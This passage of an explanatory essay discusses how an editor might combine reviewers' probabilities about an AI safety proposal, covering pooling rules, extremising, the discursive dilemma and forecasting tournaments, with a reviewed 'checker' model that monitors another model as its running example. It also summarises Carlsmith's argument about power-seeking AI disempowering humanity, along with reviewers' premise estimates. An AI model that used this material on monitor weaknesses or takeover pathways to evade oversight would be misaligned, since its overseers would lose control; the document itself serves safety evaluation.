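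The editor should check what the reviewers' numbers cover before multiplying them, because one reviewer's 70% might already allow for problems that other people could find. If the other four reviewers have done the same, multiplying their verdicts counts many of the same doubts several times. It is safer to ask each reviewer, "How likely is your own objection to be true, and how likely is it to be fatal if it is?" If a reviewer answers 60% and 50%, the editor multiplies them to get the 30% needed for the calculation. Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI also multiplies probabilities, but for a series of premises.

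### When the calculation is too harsh

Multiplying the chances of surviving each objection can make a decent proposal look hopeless, often because the objections overlap. If all five reviewers have described the same fault in different words, there is only one objection, and the proposal has a 70% chance of surviving.

Different objections can also overlap in a less obvious way, by sharing a cause. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the two models think in very similar ways. If they do, each of the five objections has a 90% chance of being fatal, and if they don't, each has a 10% chance. Each objection still has a 30% chance overall, because 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. But the objections now tend to be fatal together, so the proposal survives about 44% of the time, compared with 17% if the objections were independent. The editor should probably find out how similar the models are before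 spending much time on the separate objections.

The proposer may also be able to repair a fault. In the example with five independent objections, suppose the proposer has a two-in-three chance of fixing any real fault without creating a new one. Each objection's chance of defeating the proposal then drops from 30% to 10%, and the proposal's chance of survival rises from 17% to 59%. The reviewers would have to look at the repaired version again, since a fix for claim A might make claim C too expensive to achieve.

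Barrett and colleagues' figures show how much repairs can matter. Their panel of language models rated seven of the eight defeaters in the wider safety case between 62% and 73% likely to be right, and the eighth 19%. If all eight were independent and fatal, the case would have about three chances in 10,000 of surviving. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to fix or reduce most of these problems, so that number would be of very little use for judging a finished safety case.

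Multiplying probabilities is also wrong when a claim has several lines of support. If the laboratory had people read every report as well as the checker, a serious fault would get through only if both missed it. Suppose the editor is 80% confident that the checker alone is good enough and 70% confident that the human readers alone are. If the two are independent, the editor should multiply the doubts, which gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and raises confidence to 94%. If people and the checker miss the same faults, the second safeguard may add almost nothing, and Reviewer 1's objection would apply again.

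Bloomfield and Rushby now recommend choosing the formula to fit how the claims are related. They show how much the choice matters with an example of three claims that have probabilities of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the three claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above them |
|---|---|---|
| All three are needed, and nobody knows how they depend on one another | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | At least 55% |
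| All three are needed, and they are independent | Product of the probabilities | 61% |
| Each covers a different situation, and the situations matter equally | Average | 85% |
| Each supports the same claim, but their support largely overlaps | Highest probability | At least 90% |
| Each supports the same claim independently | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

So the same three probabilities can lead to any figure from 55% to 99.7%. The editor's judgement about how the claims fit together may matter more than getting each probability exactly right.

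The third row fits the different-conditions reading. If Reviewer 1 is thinking of difficult theoretical reports and Reviewer 4 of routine ones, the editor can weight their estimates by how common each kind is. If 70% of reports are routine, and confidence is 90% for routine reports and 40% for theoretical ones, the weighted average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. This is the right figure for a report picked at random, but not if a single failure on either kind could cause a disaster, because the checker would have to work for both.

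Bloomfield and Rushby's own use of these formulas isn't always convincing. In one example, testing gives them 95% confidence in a claim about software, and a separate analysis gives them 90%. Combining the two gives 99.5%. They then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are independent, and get 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, although adding a second method should not make the claim less believable. The testing still supports the claim even if the methods aren't independent, so a fairer calculation would be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

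Bloomfield and Rushby also returned to the cyber-misuse example, where each step depends on the one before, since the developer can't respond to an attack that nobody has detected. They read the probabilities for the later steps as already assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded. On that reading, multiplying the probabilities is correct and doesn't require independence. They get 21.8% instead of 17% because they leave out the side-claim about delays.

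### How far the developers of these methods trust the numbers

By the end of 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended the product or the sum of doubts for general use. Both methods give very low confidence in the top claim of any large safety case, whatever the argument looks like. They still consider both useful in special cases, such as a chain of steps, and for finding weak claims that deserve more attention.

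Barrett and colleagues likewise think the results are better for comparing versions of a safety case than for stating how safe a system is. They point out, for example, that a more thorough author can get a lower score. Splitting a vague claim into five precise ones gives assessors five claims to doubt instead of one, even if the argument is better. Assurance 2.0 allows assessors to correct for this by adjusting the figures by hand, but two assessors may adjust them differently.

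People who work with safety cases tend to be even more sceptical. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 of them, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods, one had a positive view, and five had no opinion or were unclear. Some doubted that anyone could reduce complicated evidence to a single number. An earlier review by Graydon and Holloway found that people who proposed such methods usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them against experiments or past cases, and that some methods gave implausible results.

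Doing without numbers also has risks. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed American-backed attack on Cuba in 1961, understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They also mention the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers relied on risk figures that were much too optimistic even though engineers had serious concerns about the seals. A reviewer who calls Reviewer 2's objection "fairly likely" could mean 30% or 70%. If five independent fatal objections each had a 30% chance of being true, the proposal would have about a 17% chance of surviving, but if each had a 70% chance, that would fall to about 0.2%.

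## Averaging reviewers' probabilities

Multiplying probabilities works when each reviewer has found a different way for a proposal to fail. When they are all estimating the same thing, an editor can average their answers instead. Averaging is the obvious method if the truth lies between those answers, because it relies on some being too high and others too low. Forecasting researchers have studied how often that happens and what to do when it doesn't.

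### When the truth lies between two estimates

Suppose two reviewers estimate the share of serious faults that the checker will catch in mathematical proofs. One says 20% and the other says 60%, so the average is 40%.

Suppose one reviewer says 20% and another says 60%, which average to 40%. If the true figure is 40%, each reviewer is wrong by 20 points and the average is right. If the true figure is 80%, the reviewers are wrong by 60 and 20 points, and the average is wrong by 40. In that case, an editor who picked one of the two answers at random would do just as well in the long run as one who averaged them, and the reviewer who said 60% was closer than the average.

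Two estimates *bracket* the truth when it lies between them. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) explains that averaging never does worse than the average expert, and with some bracketing it can do much better. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, found that many people don't see why bracketing matters. They wrongly expected the average of two people's estimates to be no more accurate than a typical one of them.

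Forecasters often square the errors so that large mistakes count for more. An exact identity then holds:

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance between the estimates and their mean. Here it is 20² = 400, whatever the truth is. If the truth is 40, the average squared error is also 400, so the squared error of the mean is 400 − 400 = 0. If the truth is 80, the average squared error is (60² + 20²) / 2 = 2,000, so the squared error of the mean is 2,000 − 400 = 1,600. Measured by squared error, the mean beats the average reviewer whenever two reviewers disagree, even if their estimates don't bracket the truth. But in the second case the mean is still off by 40 points, so the editor has a bad estimate.

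If two people's errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, their estimates would bracket the truth half the time. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025), in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, found much lower rates when one person guessed twice. Their roughly 2,400 participants answered questions such as what percentage of the world's tea China produces. The two guesses bracketed the truth 21% of the time in one experiment and 18% in another, but 36% and 42% when people made the second guess by imagining a friend who often disagrees with them. Imagining the friend made the average of the two guesses more accurate on hard questions but less accurate on easy ones, where the first guess was already close.

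Two reviewers should bracket the truth more often than one person guessing twice, but only if they differ in relevant ways. Soll says in the Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* that bracketing depends on people having different perspectives, information and training. If five reviewers err independently and are each as likely to guess too high as too low, the truth would fall outside the range of their estimates only one time in 16. If the same misleading trial gives each of them an 80% chance of guessing too high, this would happen about one time in three (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵).

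Two estimates can bracket the true value of a quantity, such as the share of faults the checker catches. A single event either happens or doesn't, so forecasts of 20% and 60% are both too low if it happens and both too high if it doesn't. Averaging them still gives a better Brier score than the two forecasts get on average, where lower is better. If the event happens, the two forecasts score 0.64 and 0.16, which is 0.40 on average, while a forecast of 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, the two forecasts score 0.20 on average and the 40% forecast scores 0.16. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) shows that the averaged forecast can never score worse than the mean of the separate scores. This follows from how the Brier score is calculated and holds even if every forecaster is badly wrong, so it isn't evidence that the truth tends to lie in the middle.

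### The main pooling rules

A *pooling rule* is a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. Suppose the five reviewers give probabilities of 40%, 10%, 80%, 90% and 90% to the weaker version of claim B, that the two models' mistakes overlap little enough for the checker to be useful.

The *mean* adds the probabilities and divides by the number of people:

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

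The *median* is the middle answer. The *geometric mean of odds* first turns each probability into odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), so that 80% becomes 4 and 10% becomes 1/9. It then multiplies the odds, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability:

*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and *p* = *O* / (1 + *O*)

Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer. *Extremising* pushes a pooled figure away from 50%, for example by raising *O* to a power *d* greater than 1 before converting it back to a probability. The table uses *d* = 1.5 and shows the results if Reviewer 2 says 1% instead of 10%.

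| Rule | Reviewer 2 says 10% | Reviewer 2 says 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62% | 60% |
| Median | 80% | 80% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 65% | 54% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | 72% | 56% |

When Reviewer 2's answer changes from 10% to 1%, the median stays the same and the mean barely changes. The geometric mean of odds drops by 11 points, because it takes a lot of evidence to justify moving from 10% to 1%. The larger drop is useful if Reviewer 2 has that evidence, but misleading if Reviewer 2 is careless with small numbers. A single answer of 0% would make the pooled figure 0%, whatever the other reviewers thought.

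The geometric mean of odds is also less affected than the ordinary mean by reviewers who have nothing to add. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* considers a case where one of an AI forecaster's five runs fails. If the other four give 95% and the failed run counts as 50%, the ordinary mean falls by about 9 percentage points, but the geometric mean of odds falls by only about 4. The paper's case for the geometric mean is empirical, though, and in one of its comparisons the geometric mean did not consistently beat the ordinary mean.

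The choice of rule often makes little difference. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) pooled sets of ten AI forecasts and found that the mean, the median, and a mean without the highest and lowest answers performed about equally well, and all did far better than a single forecast. But repeated forecasts from one AI system probably differ less than these five reviewers' probabilities do. If an editor needs 75% confidence to go ahead, only the median, of all the rules in the table, gives a high enough probability.

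### Why the best answer can lie outside the range

All the rules except extremising give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates. That answer can be wrong even when every reviewer has judged the evidence perfectly.

Suppose two reviewers start with no view about claim B, so each gives it 50%, or odds of 1. One studies the records of the checker's mistakes, the other studies how the two models were trained, and both arrive at 80%. Odds of 4 mean that each has found evidence four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who knew both would multiply them:

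1 × 4 × 4 = 16, and 16 / 17 ≈ 94%.

If both reviewers had read the same records, they would have only one piece of evidence between them and the answer would stay at 80%. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example with coins. Somebody picks a coin at random from a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin. A person who sees it land heads once should give a probability of 2/3 that it is two-headed. If two people each say 2/3, the best pooled answer is 2/3 if they watched the same flip and 4/5 if they watched different flips. The editor can't tell from the forecasts alone whether the reviewers relied on the same evidence, and has to ask what each reviewer saw.

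Satopää proves a general version in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*. Suppose forecasters have different information and each uses it accurately. A rule that always gives an answer strictly between their lowest and highest forecasts when they disagree can never, in practice, use all of that information. This is a serious problem for the truth-in-between reading, because a well-informed panel may together have the evidence for an answer higher than any member's.

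The five reviewers each gave the proposal a 70% chance, but the pooled probability depends on how they reached that figure. It was about 17% when each had found a separate fatal objection. It would be 70% if they had all relied on the same evidence, and about 99% if they had started from 50% and each had independent evidence in the proposal's favour.

The starting point matters too. In general, two people with independent evidence should combine their odds like this:

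*O* = *o*₁ × *o*₂ / prior odds

The prior odds are the odds both reviewers would have given before seeing their evidence. Suppose two reviewers each give a proposal a 30% chance. If they started at 50%, then both found evidence against it, and the pooled figure is about 16%. If they started at 10%, because most such proposals fail, then both found evidence in its favour, and the pooled figure is about 62%. In the second case, pushing the average away from 50% would have moved it in the wrong direction.

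In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), Neyman and Roughgarden therefore average the forecasts and move the average away from the prior. They show that this gives a better guarantee of accuracy than averaging alone, provided that each additional expert's information adds less than the previous expert's. For five experts, their formula multiplies the average's distance from the prior by about 1.5. An average of 62% becomes roughly 68% if the prior is 50%, but 84% if the prior is 20%. Nobody knows the right prior for a new kind of safety proposal, so the editor would have to guess it.

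### How extremising did in forecasting tournaments

Much of the practical evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why pooled forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. One reason is that probabilities stop at 0 and 1. Someone who should say 95% can be too high by at most 5 points but too low by far more, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median avoids this problem, and the geometric mean of odds arguably does too. The other reason, which affects every averaging rule, is that people sensibly keep their forecasts closer to 50% because they know they have seen only part of the evidence, but the group as a whole has seen more of it.

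*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested an extremising formula on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events. The formula beat several widely used pooling rules. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner and colleagues, 2014) corrected each person's forecasts for typical over- or underconfidence before averaging the log odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and gave a better answer on 86% of the questions.

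These results are good evidence that extremising helps on geopolitical questions with many forecasters, but the right amount is much less certain. For the geopolitical data, the best power could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.9. Those powers would turn the five reviewers' 65% into anything from 68% to 92%.

People have nevertheless applied the tournament's settings to AI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reports that a tournament algorithm might turn a diverse group's 30% into 15% or 10%, and suggests that someone who takes others' views as seriously as their own might similarly cut a 20% forecast of transformative AI to 10% or 7%. This seems hard to justify. People who make long-range AI forecasts have read many of the same arguments, so their evidence overlaps heavily, and no past cases show how large the adjustment should be.

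### When a minority knows better

If only one or two reviewers know an important fact, most pooling rules will give it too little weight. The psychologist Dražen Prelec and his colleagues devised the *surprisingly popular* method to look for such cases. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

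For example, many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg also know the mistake is common, so they too expect many others to say Philadelphia. "Not Philadelphia" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, and the method chooses it even though it lost the vote.

Suppose an editor asks 50 researchers whether the two models share serious blind spots, and how many of the 50 they expect to say yes. Twenty say yes, but the average prediction was ten. "Yes" is surprisingly popular, which suggests that those who said it know something the rest don't. With five reviewers, one vote changes the share saying yes by 20 percentage points, so the result would be very rough.

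The method works if people who know the truth are better at predicting the disagreement than people who don't. It can fail when a mistaken minority is larger than everybody expected, and a new research field may well contain a few such minorities. The method's answer is probably best treated as a reason to ask the minority what they know.

### Equal weight, or better reasons?

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem with two people. Adam Elga and David Christensen defend the *equal-weight view*, which says that when two people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging disagree, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. In Christensen's example, two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, neither has much reason to think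 the other made the mistake, and both should become less confident in their answers.

Elga adds that favouring one's own answer leads to an absurd result. If Reviewer 4 could assume, each time they disagreed, that Reviewer 2 was probably wrong, then after enough disagreements Reviewer 4 would conclude that Reviewer 2 was a worse judge without checking any answers.

Thomas Kelly replies that this leaves out the evidence the two people were judging. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, while the other misreads it and says 80%. If both move to 50%, the first person has given up the correct answer because the other made a mistake. Kelly agrees that a peer's opinion counts, but thinks the original evidence still counts as well. A defender of equal weight can answer that the person who misread the evidence feels just as sure of having read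 it correctly.

The equal-weight view is also hard to state precisely. *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (2009) examines several formal versions and finds that the most obvious ones don't work. One problem with plain averaging is that the result depends on whether reviewers average before or after updating on new evidence. Two reviewers give claim B 80% and 20%, and then both learn of a new test result that is four times as likely if the claim is true. If they average first, they start from 50% and update to 80%. If they update first, they reach 94% and 50%, which average to 72%. The order shouldn't matter, since they have the same information either way. Taking the geometric mean of their odds instead gives 80% in either order.

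Kelly's point seems more useful for a review panel. The restaurant friends have only two numbers to compare, but reviewers write down their reasons, so an editor can see that Reviewer 2 has data on shared errors while Reviewers 4 and 5 have only the trial. The five are probably not peers on claim B anyway. Equal weight makes more sense when the editor can't follow the arguments or can't tell who knows more, which will sometimes be the case with technical proposals.

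### A tournament where both groups missed in the same direction

In 2022, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were subject experts, and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025.

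Experts working in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, a large gain. But individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The medians probably did slightly better than predicting no change, but no better than extending the trend.

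On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

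An event with a probability of 9% sometimes happens, and these four outcomes are related, so they aren't four separate failures. Still, the two groups seem to have shared an error that no average of their forecasts could correct. Extremising would have made the error worse. For the Olympiad result, combining 8.6% and 2.3% as independent evidence from an even prior gives about 0.2%.

The climate questions show the same problem with quantities. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Because both forecasts were too low, averaging them gained nothing. Their average, $4.00, was off by $3.50, which is also the average of the two groups' errors.

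*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes similar results from forecasts that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. Feedback can therefore reduce a shared error, but not for everyone, and only when the questions are eventually answered.

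### AI forecasters and superforecasters

An editor could also ask AI systems for probabilities. People began publicly disputing how good these systems are in July 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that they had caught up with the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026) relied partly on stories from company founders, one of whom said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market.

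The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, then published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It could not statistically distinguish several AI systems' scores from the superforecasters'. One of these systems, from Cassi AI, was the first known to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. The institute warned that its human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the statistical adjustment it used to compare them with later AI forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

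Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The people in the comparison had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment also thought that many of the questions were too easy to answer from databases, and that AI systems might be copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections to that benchmark are reasonable.

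Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with AI systems on the same current Metaculus questions, which avoids the problem of the old human forecasts. The table shows how a team of the best AI systems scored relative to the professionals, where 0 means a tie.

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
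| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The best AI teams are now about as accurate as professional forecasters on this kind of question, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who also works with an AI forecasting company, considers AI systems close to the best people, though a year earlier he thought they couldn't compete.

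Averaging everyone's probabilities can give worse results than averaging only those of the best forecasters. In Wilson's results, a team of the ten best AI systems nearly tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 scored −12.1. Adding members helps only if they bring enough information to make up for their errors. For a new safety proposal, the editor has no such scores for choosing the best reviewers.

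### Questions that never get an answer

Nearly all of these improvements require knowing the outcomes of past forecasts. Without them, we can't tell how far to extremise, whose overconfidence to correct through recalibration, or which forecasters to put on a team of the best. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

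Reviewers' probabilities for safety proposals are also hard to check against outcomes. If the laboratory rejects the checker, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. If the laboratory adopts it, a serious fault counts against it only if somebody notices, so a checker that misses the same faults as everyone else will appear to have a good record, and the reviewer who gave it 90% will seem to have been right.

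The editor can ask the reviewers for a prediction that can be checked. Outside researchers could collect 100 faults from real reports, and each reviewer could predict how many the checker will catch. If it catches 55 and all five reviewers predicted more than 80, the editor learns that the panel is too optimistic. No pooling rule could have revealed this. The test is weaker evidence about future models. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risk, so the best short-run forecasters did not favour any particular answer. But the checker's results on real faults are a much better guide to its performance next year than a short-run question such as the price of hydrogen is to the risk of human extinction.

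Without any such test, the ordinary mean or median is probably a safer default than an extremised figure, if the reviewers are estimating the same thing. Choosing the rule before the estimates arrive helps, because an editor who already likes the checker could otherwise see that the five answers have a median of 80% and a mean of 62%, and find a good reason to prefer the median.

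## Judging the parts of an argument or judging the whole

A pooling rule combines answers to one question, but an editor with a proposal made of several claims has to choose which question to ask. The reviewers could judge each claim and leave the editor to work out the verdict, or judge only the proposal as a whole. For the checker, the two approaches give opposite results. Claims A, B and C each pass by four votes to one, so the panel approves the proposal if it votes on the claims, but rejects it by three to two if it votes on the proposal itself.

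None of the reviewers has reasoned badly. Each of the three critics rejects a different claim and is outvoted on it, but together they form a majority against the proposal. If Reviewers 4 and 5 dropped out, every claim would still pass by two to one, although all three remaining reviewers would reject the proposal.

### A problem that lawyers noticed first

Legal scholars found this problem in courts with several judges. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) complained that theories of judging described how one judge decides a case and neglected how a group does. Their standard example, used again in *The Many as One* (2004), is a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One of three judges accepts both points, the second accepts only that there was a valid contract, and the third accepts only that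 there was a breach. Two of the three accept each point, but only one finds the defendant liable.

Lawyers call this the *doctrinal paradox*. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) gives the example of Arizona v. Fulminante, a US Supreme Court case in which the judges had to decide, among other things, whether a confession was coerced.

The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, pointed out that any group can face the same problem if it judges several connected statements. The general version is now called the *discursive dilemma*. They also proved that replacing majority voting with some other rule doesn't get rid of it. Their theorem concerns rules that turn individual yes-or-no judgements into group judgements and meet three conditions:

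- The rule works for every combination of views, as long as each person's own views are consistent and complete.
- It doesn't matter who holds which view.
- The rule treats all statements alike, and the group's judgement on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement.

No such rule can guarantee that the group's judgements are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them.

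A case with three people and two claims shows why. Ann accepts both claims, Bob accepts only the first, and Cara accepts only the second. Three statements then have exactly two supporters each: "the first claim is true", "the second claim is true" and "the claims are not both true". Under a rule that meets the conditions, the group has to accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it also contradicts itself, because it has rejected each claim but must accept that both are true, since it has to take a position on whether they are.

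A panel therefore has to give something up. The table applies List and Pettit's more practical options to the checker.

| What the panel gives up | What it does instead | Result for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Handling every combination of views | Discusses the claims until views line up along a single scale | Fails unless someone changes their mind |
| Counting everyone equally | Lets one person decide | Depends on who that is |
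| Treating all statements alike | Votes on A, B and C, then draws the conclusion | Approved |
| Answering every question | Accepts only statements that everyone supports | No decision |

The first option requires lining people up so that, for every claim, those who accept it all stand on one side of those who reject it. A lone critic of a claim must then stand at one end of the line. Since a line has only two ends and the checker has three lone critics, no such order exists.

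### Which vote is right more often

Supporters of voting on the claims (*premise-based* voting) want the group to have reasons that others can examine. A proposer who learns only that a laboratory rejected the checker by three to two doesn't know what to fix. Supporters of voting on the verdict (*conclusion-based* voting) reply that a group often needs to agree only on what to do. Voting on the verdict also works when someone has a good objection that the list of claims leaves out, such as the worry that sound reports all rest on one unproven assumption.

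Accuracy depends on what the reviewers are good at judging. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 70% chance of being right about each claim, independently of the other claims and the other reviewers. The table shows how often the panel would approve the checker.

| What is true | Approved by votes on the claims | Approved by a vote on the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims are true | 59% | 22% |
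| Only claim B is false | 11% | 3% |

Voting on the proposal as a whole leads to rejection much more often. If all three claims are true, a reviewer who is right about each claim 70% of the time will accept all three only 0.7³ = 34% of the time, so a majority will usually reject a sound proposal. Adding reviewers of the same ability makes that rejection more likely. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* shows that in very large groups of such reviewers, votes on the claims almost always lead to the right verdict, while a vote on the conclusion almost always leads to rejection. With three claims, this happens whenever each person's accuracy on each claim is between 50% and about 79%.

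For safety proposals, approving a bad plan may be much worse than rejecting a good one. If the two situations in the table are equally common, the vote on the proposal does better once a wrong approval is about four times as bad as a wrong rejection. If only one proposal in five is sound, the two methods do about equally well even when both mistakes are equally bad.

*The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) finds a similar trade-off for plans that rest on two claims. Voting on each claim is best if wrong approvals and wrong rejections count equally, but the ranking of voting methods can change if they don't. The paper also proposes a compromise, which approves a plan if the people who accept every claim outnumber the critics of each claim taken separately. Extended to three claims, this rule would approve the checker, because Reviewers 4 and 5 accept all three and each claim has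 only one critic.

Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, distinguish reaching the right verdict from reaching it for the right reasons. Voting on each claim is always better for reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. Voting on the conclusion can be right more often when the group is small, its members aren't very accurate and few proposals are sound, because a reviewer can reject a bad plan for the wrong reason. For example, Reviewer 3 might reject the checker because of its cost when the real problem is that the models share blind spots. The verdict would be correct, but the proposer might spend months making the checker cheaper.

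The assumption that reviewers judge each claim separately may also be wrong. List describes a space agency's board whose members can often tell that a shuttle is unsafe but can't agree on which part is faulty. Suppose the checker has one fault, and each reviewer has a 60% chance of sensing that something is wrong but is equally likely to blame A, B or C. The reviewers then reject the proposal 68% of the time if they vote on it as a whole, but only 17% of the time if they vote on each claim, because three of them have to blame the same claim. Experienced reviewers of a new safety proposal could easily sense a fault without being able to locate it.

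*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) points out that it isn't clear how often the choice of vote matters in practice. In the example with 70% accuracy, the two votes disagree 36% of the time when all three claims are true, which is often enough to worry an editor.

Voting on each claim also gives reviewers who want to block the proposal a reason to reject claims they accept. If Reviewers 2 and 3 both pretended to doubt claim A, it would fail by three to two, and the proposal would fail too. A simple vote on the proposal gives them no reason to pretend. Asking for evidence with every rejection makes this tactic harder, though a clever reviewer can usually find some justification.

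The editor may be biased too. In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, Bonnefon asked 1,092 people how a divided committee should decide whether an employee met two requirements for a new post. When the requirements were easy to combine, 50% preferred separate votes on each requirement if the post was desirable, but only 35% did if nobody wanted it. Separate votes gave the employee the post in both cases, so people seem to have favoured the kinder result. In *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (2009), Bonnefon showed 260 people the same pattern of votes twice. 61% followed the separate votes when the question was whether an employee was "competent and motivated", but only 45% did when it was whether the employee was "incompetent and unmotivated".

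Kornhauser and Sager (1993) suggest in *The One and the Many* that judges discuss which method suits the case and then vote on the method. As with pooling rules, an editor would do better to choose the method before the reviews arrive.

Neither vote reflects how good anyone's evidence is. Four reviewers accept claim B, but the research on shared errors supports the one who rejects it. The editor can instead decide each claim on the evidence, without counting votes. Voting makes more sense when the editor can't follow the evidence or when the reviewers are about equally knowledgeable.

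### Nine reviews of one argument

Reviewers of safety proposals rarely record a judgement on every step of an argument. Reviewers of a well-known argument about AI risk did, so it provides a useful test, even though it isn't a safety proposal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power. The argument has six premises, and the probability of each assumes that the earlier ones are true:

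1. *Timelines:* It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people.
2. *Incentives:* There are strong incentives to build such systems.
3. *Alignment difficulty:* It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
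4. *High-impact failures:* Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. *Disempowerment:* This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. *Catastrophe:* That loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future.

In the original 2021 draft, Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. By 2022, Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.

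Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities and main objections. Nine of the 12 reviewers whose comments are public gave a probability for every premise and for the conclusion.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
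| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
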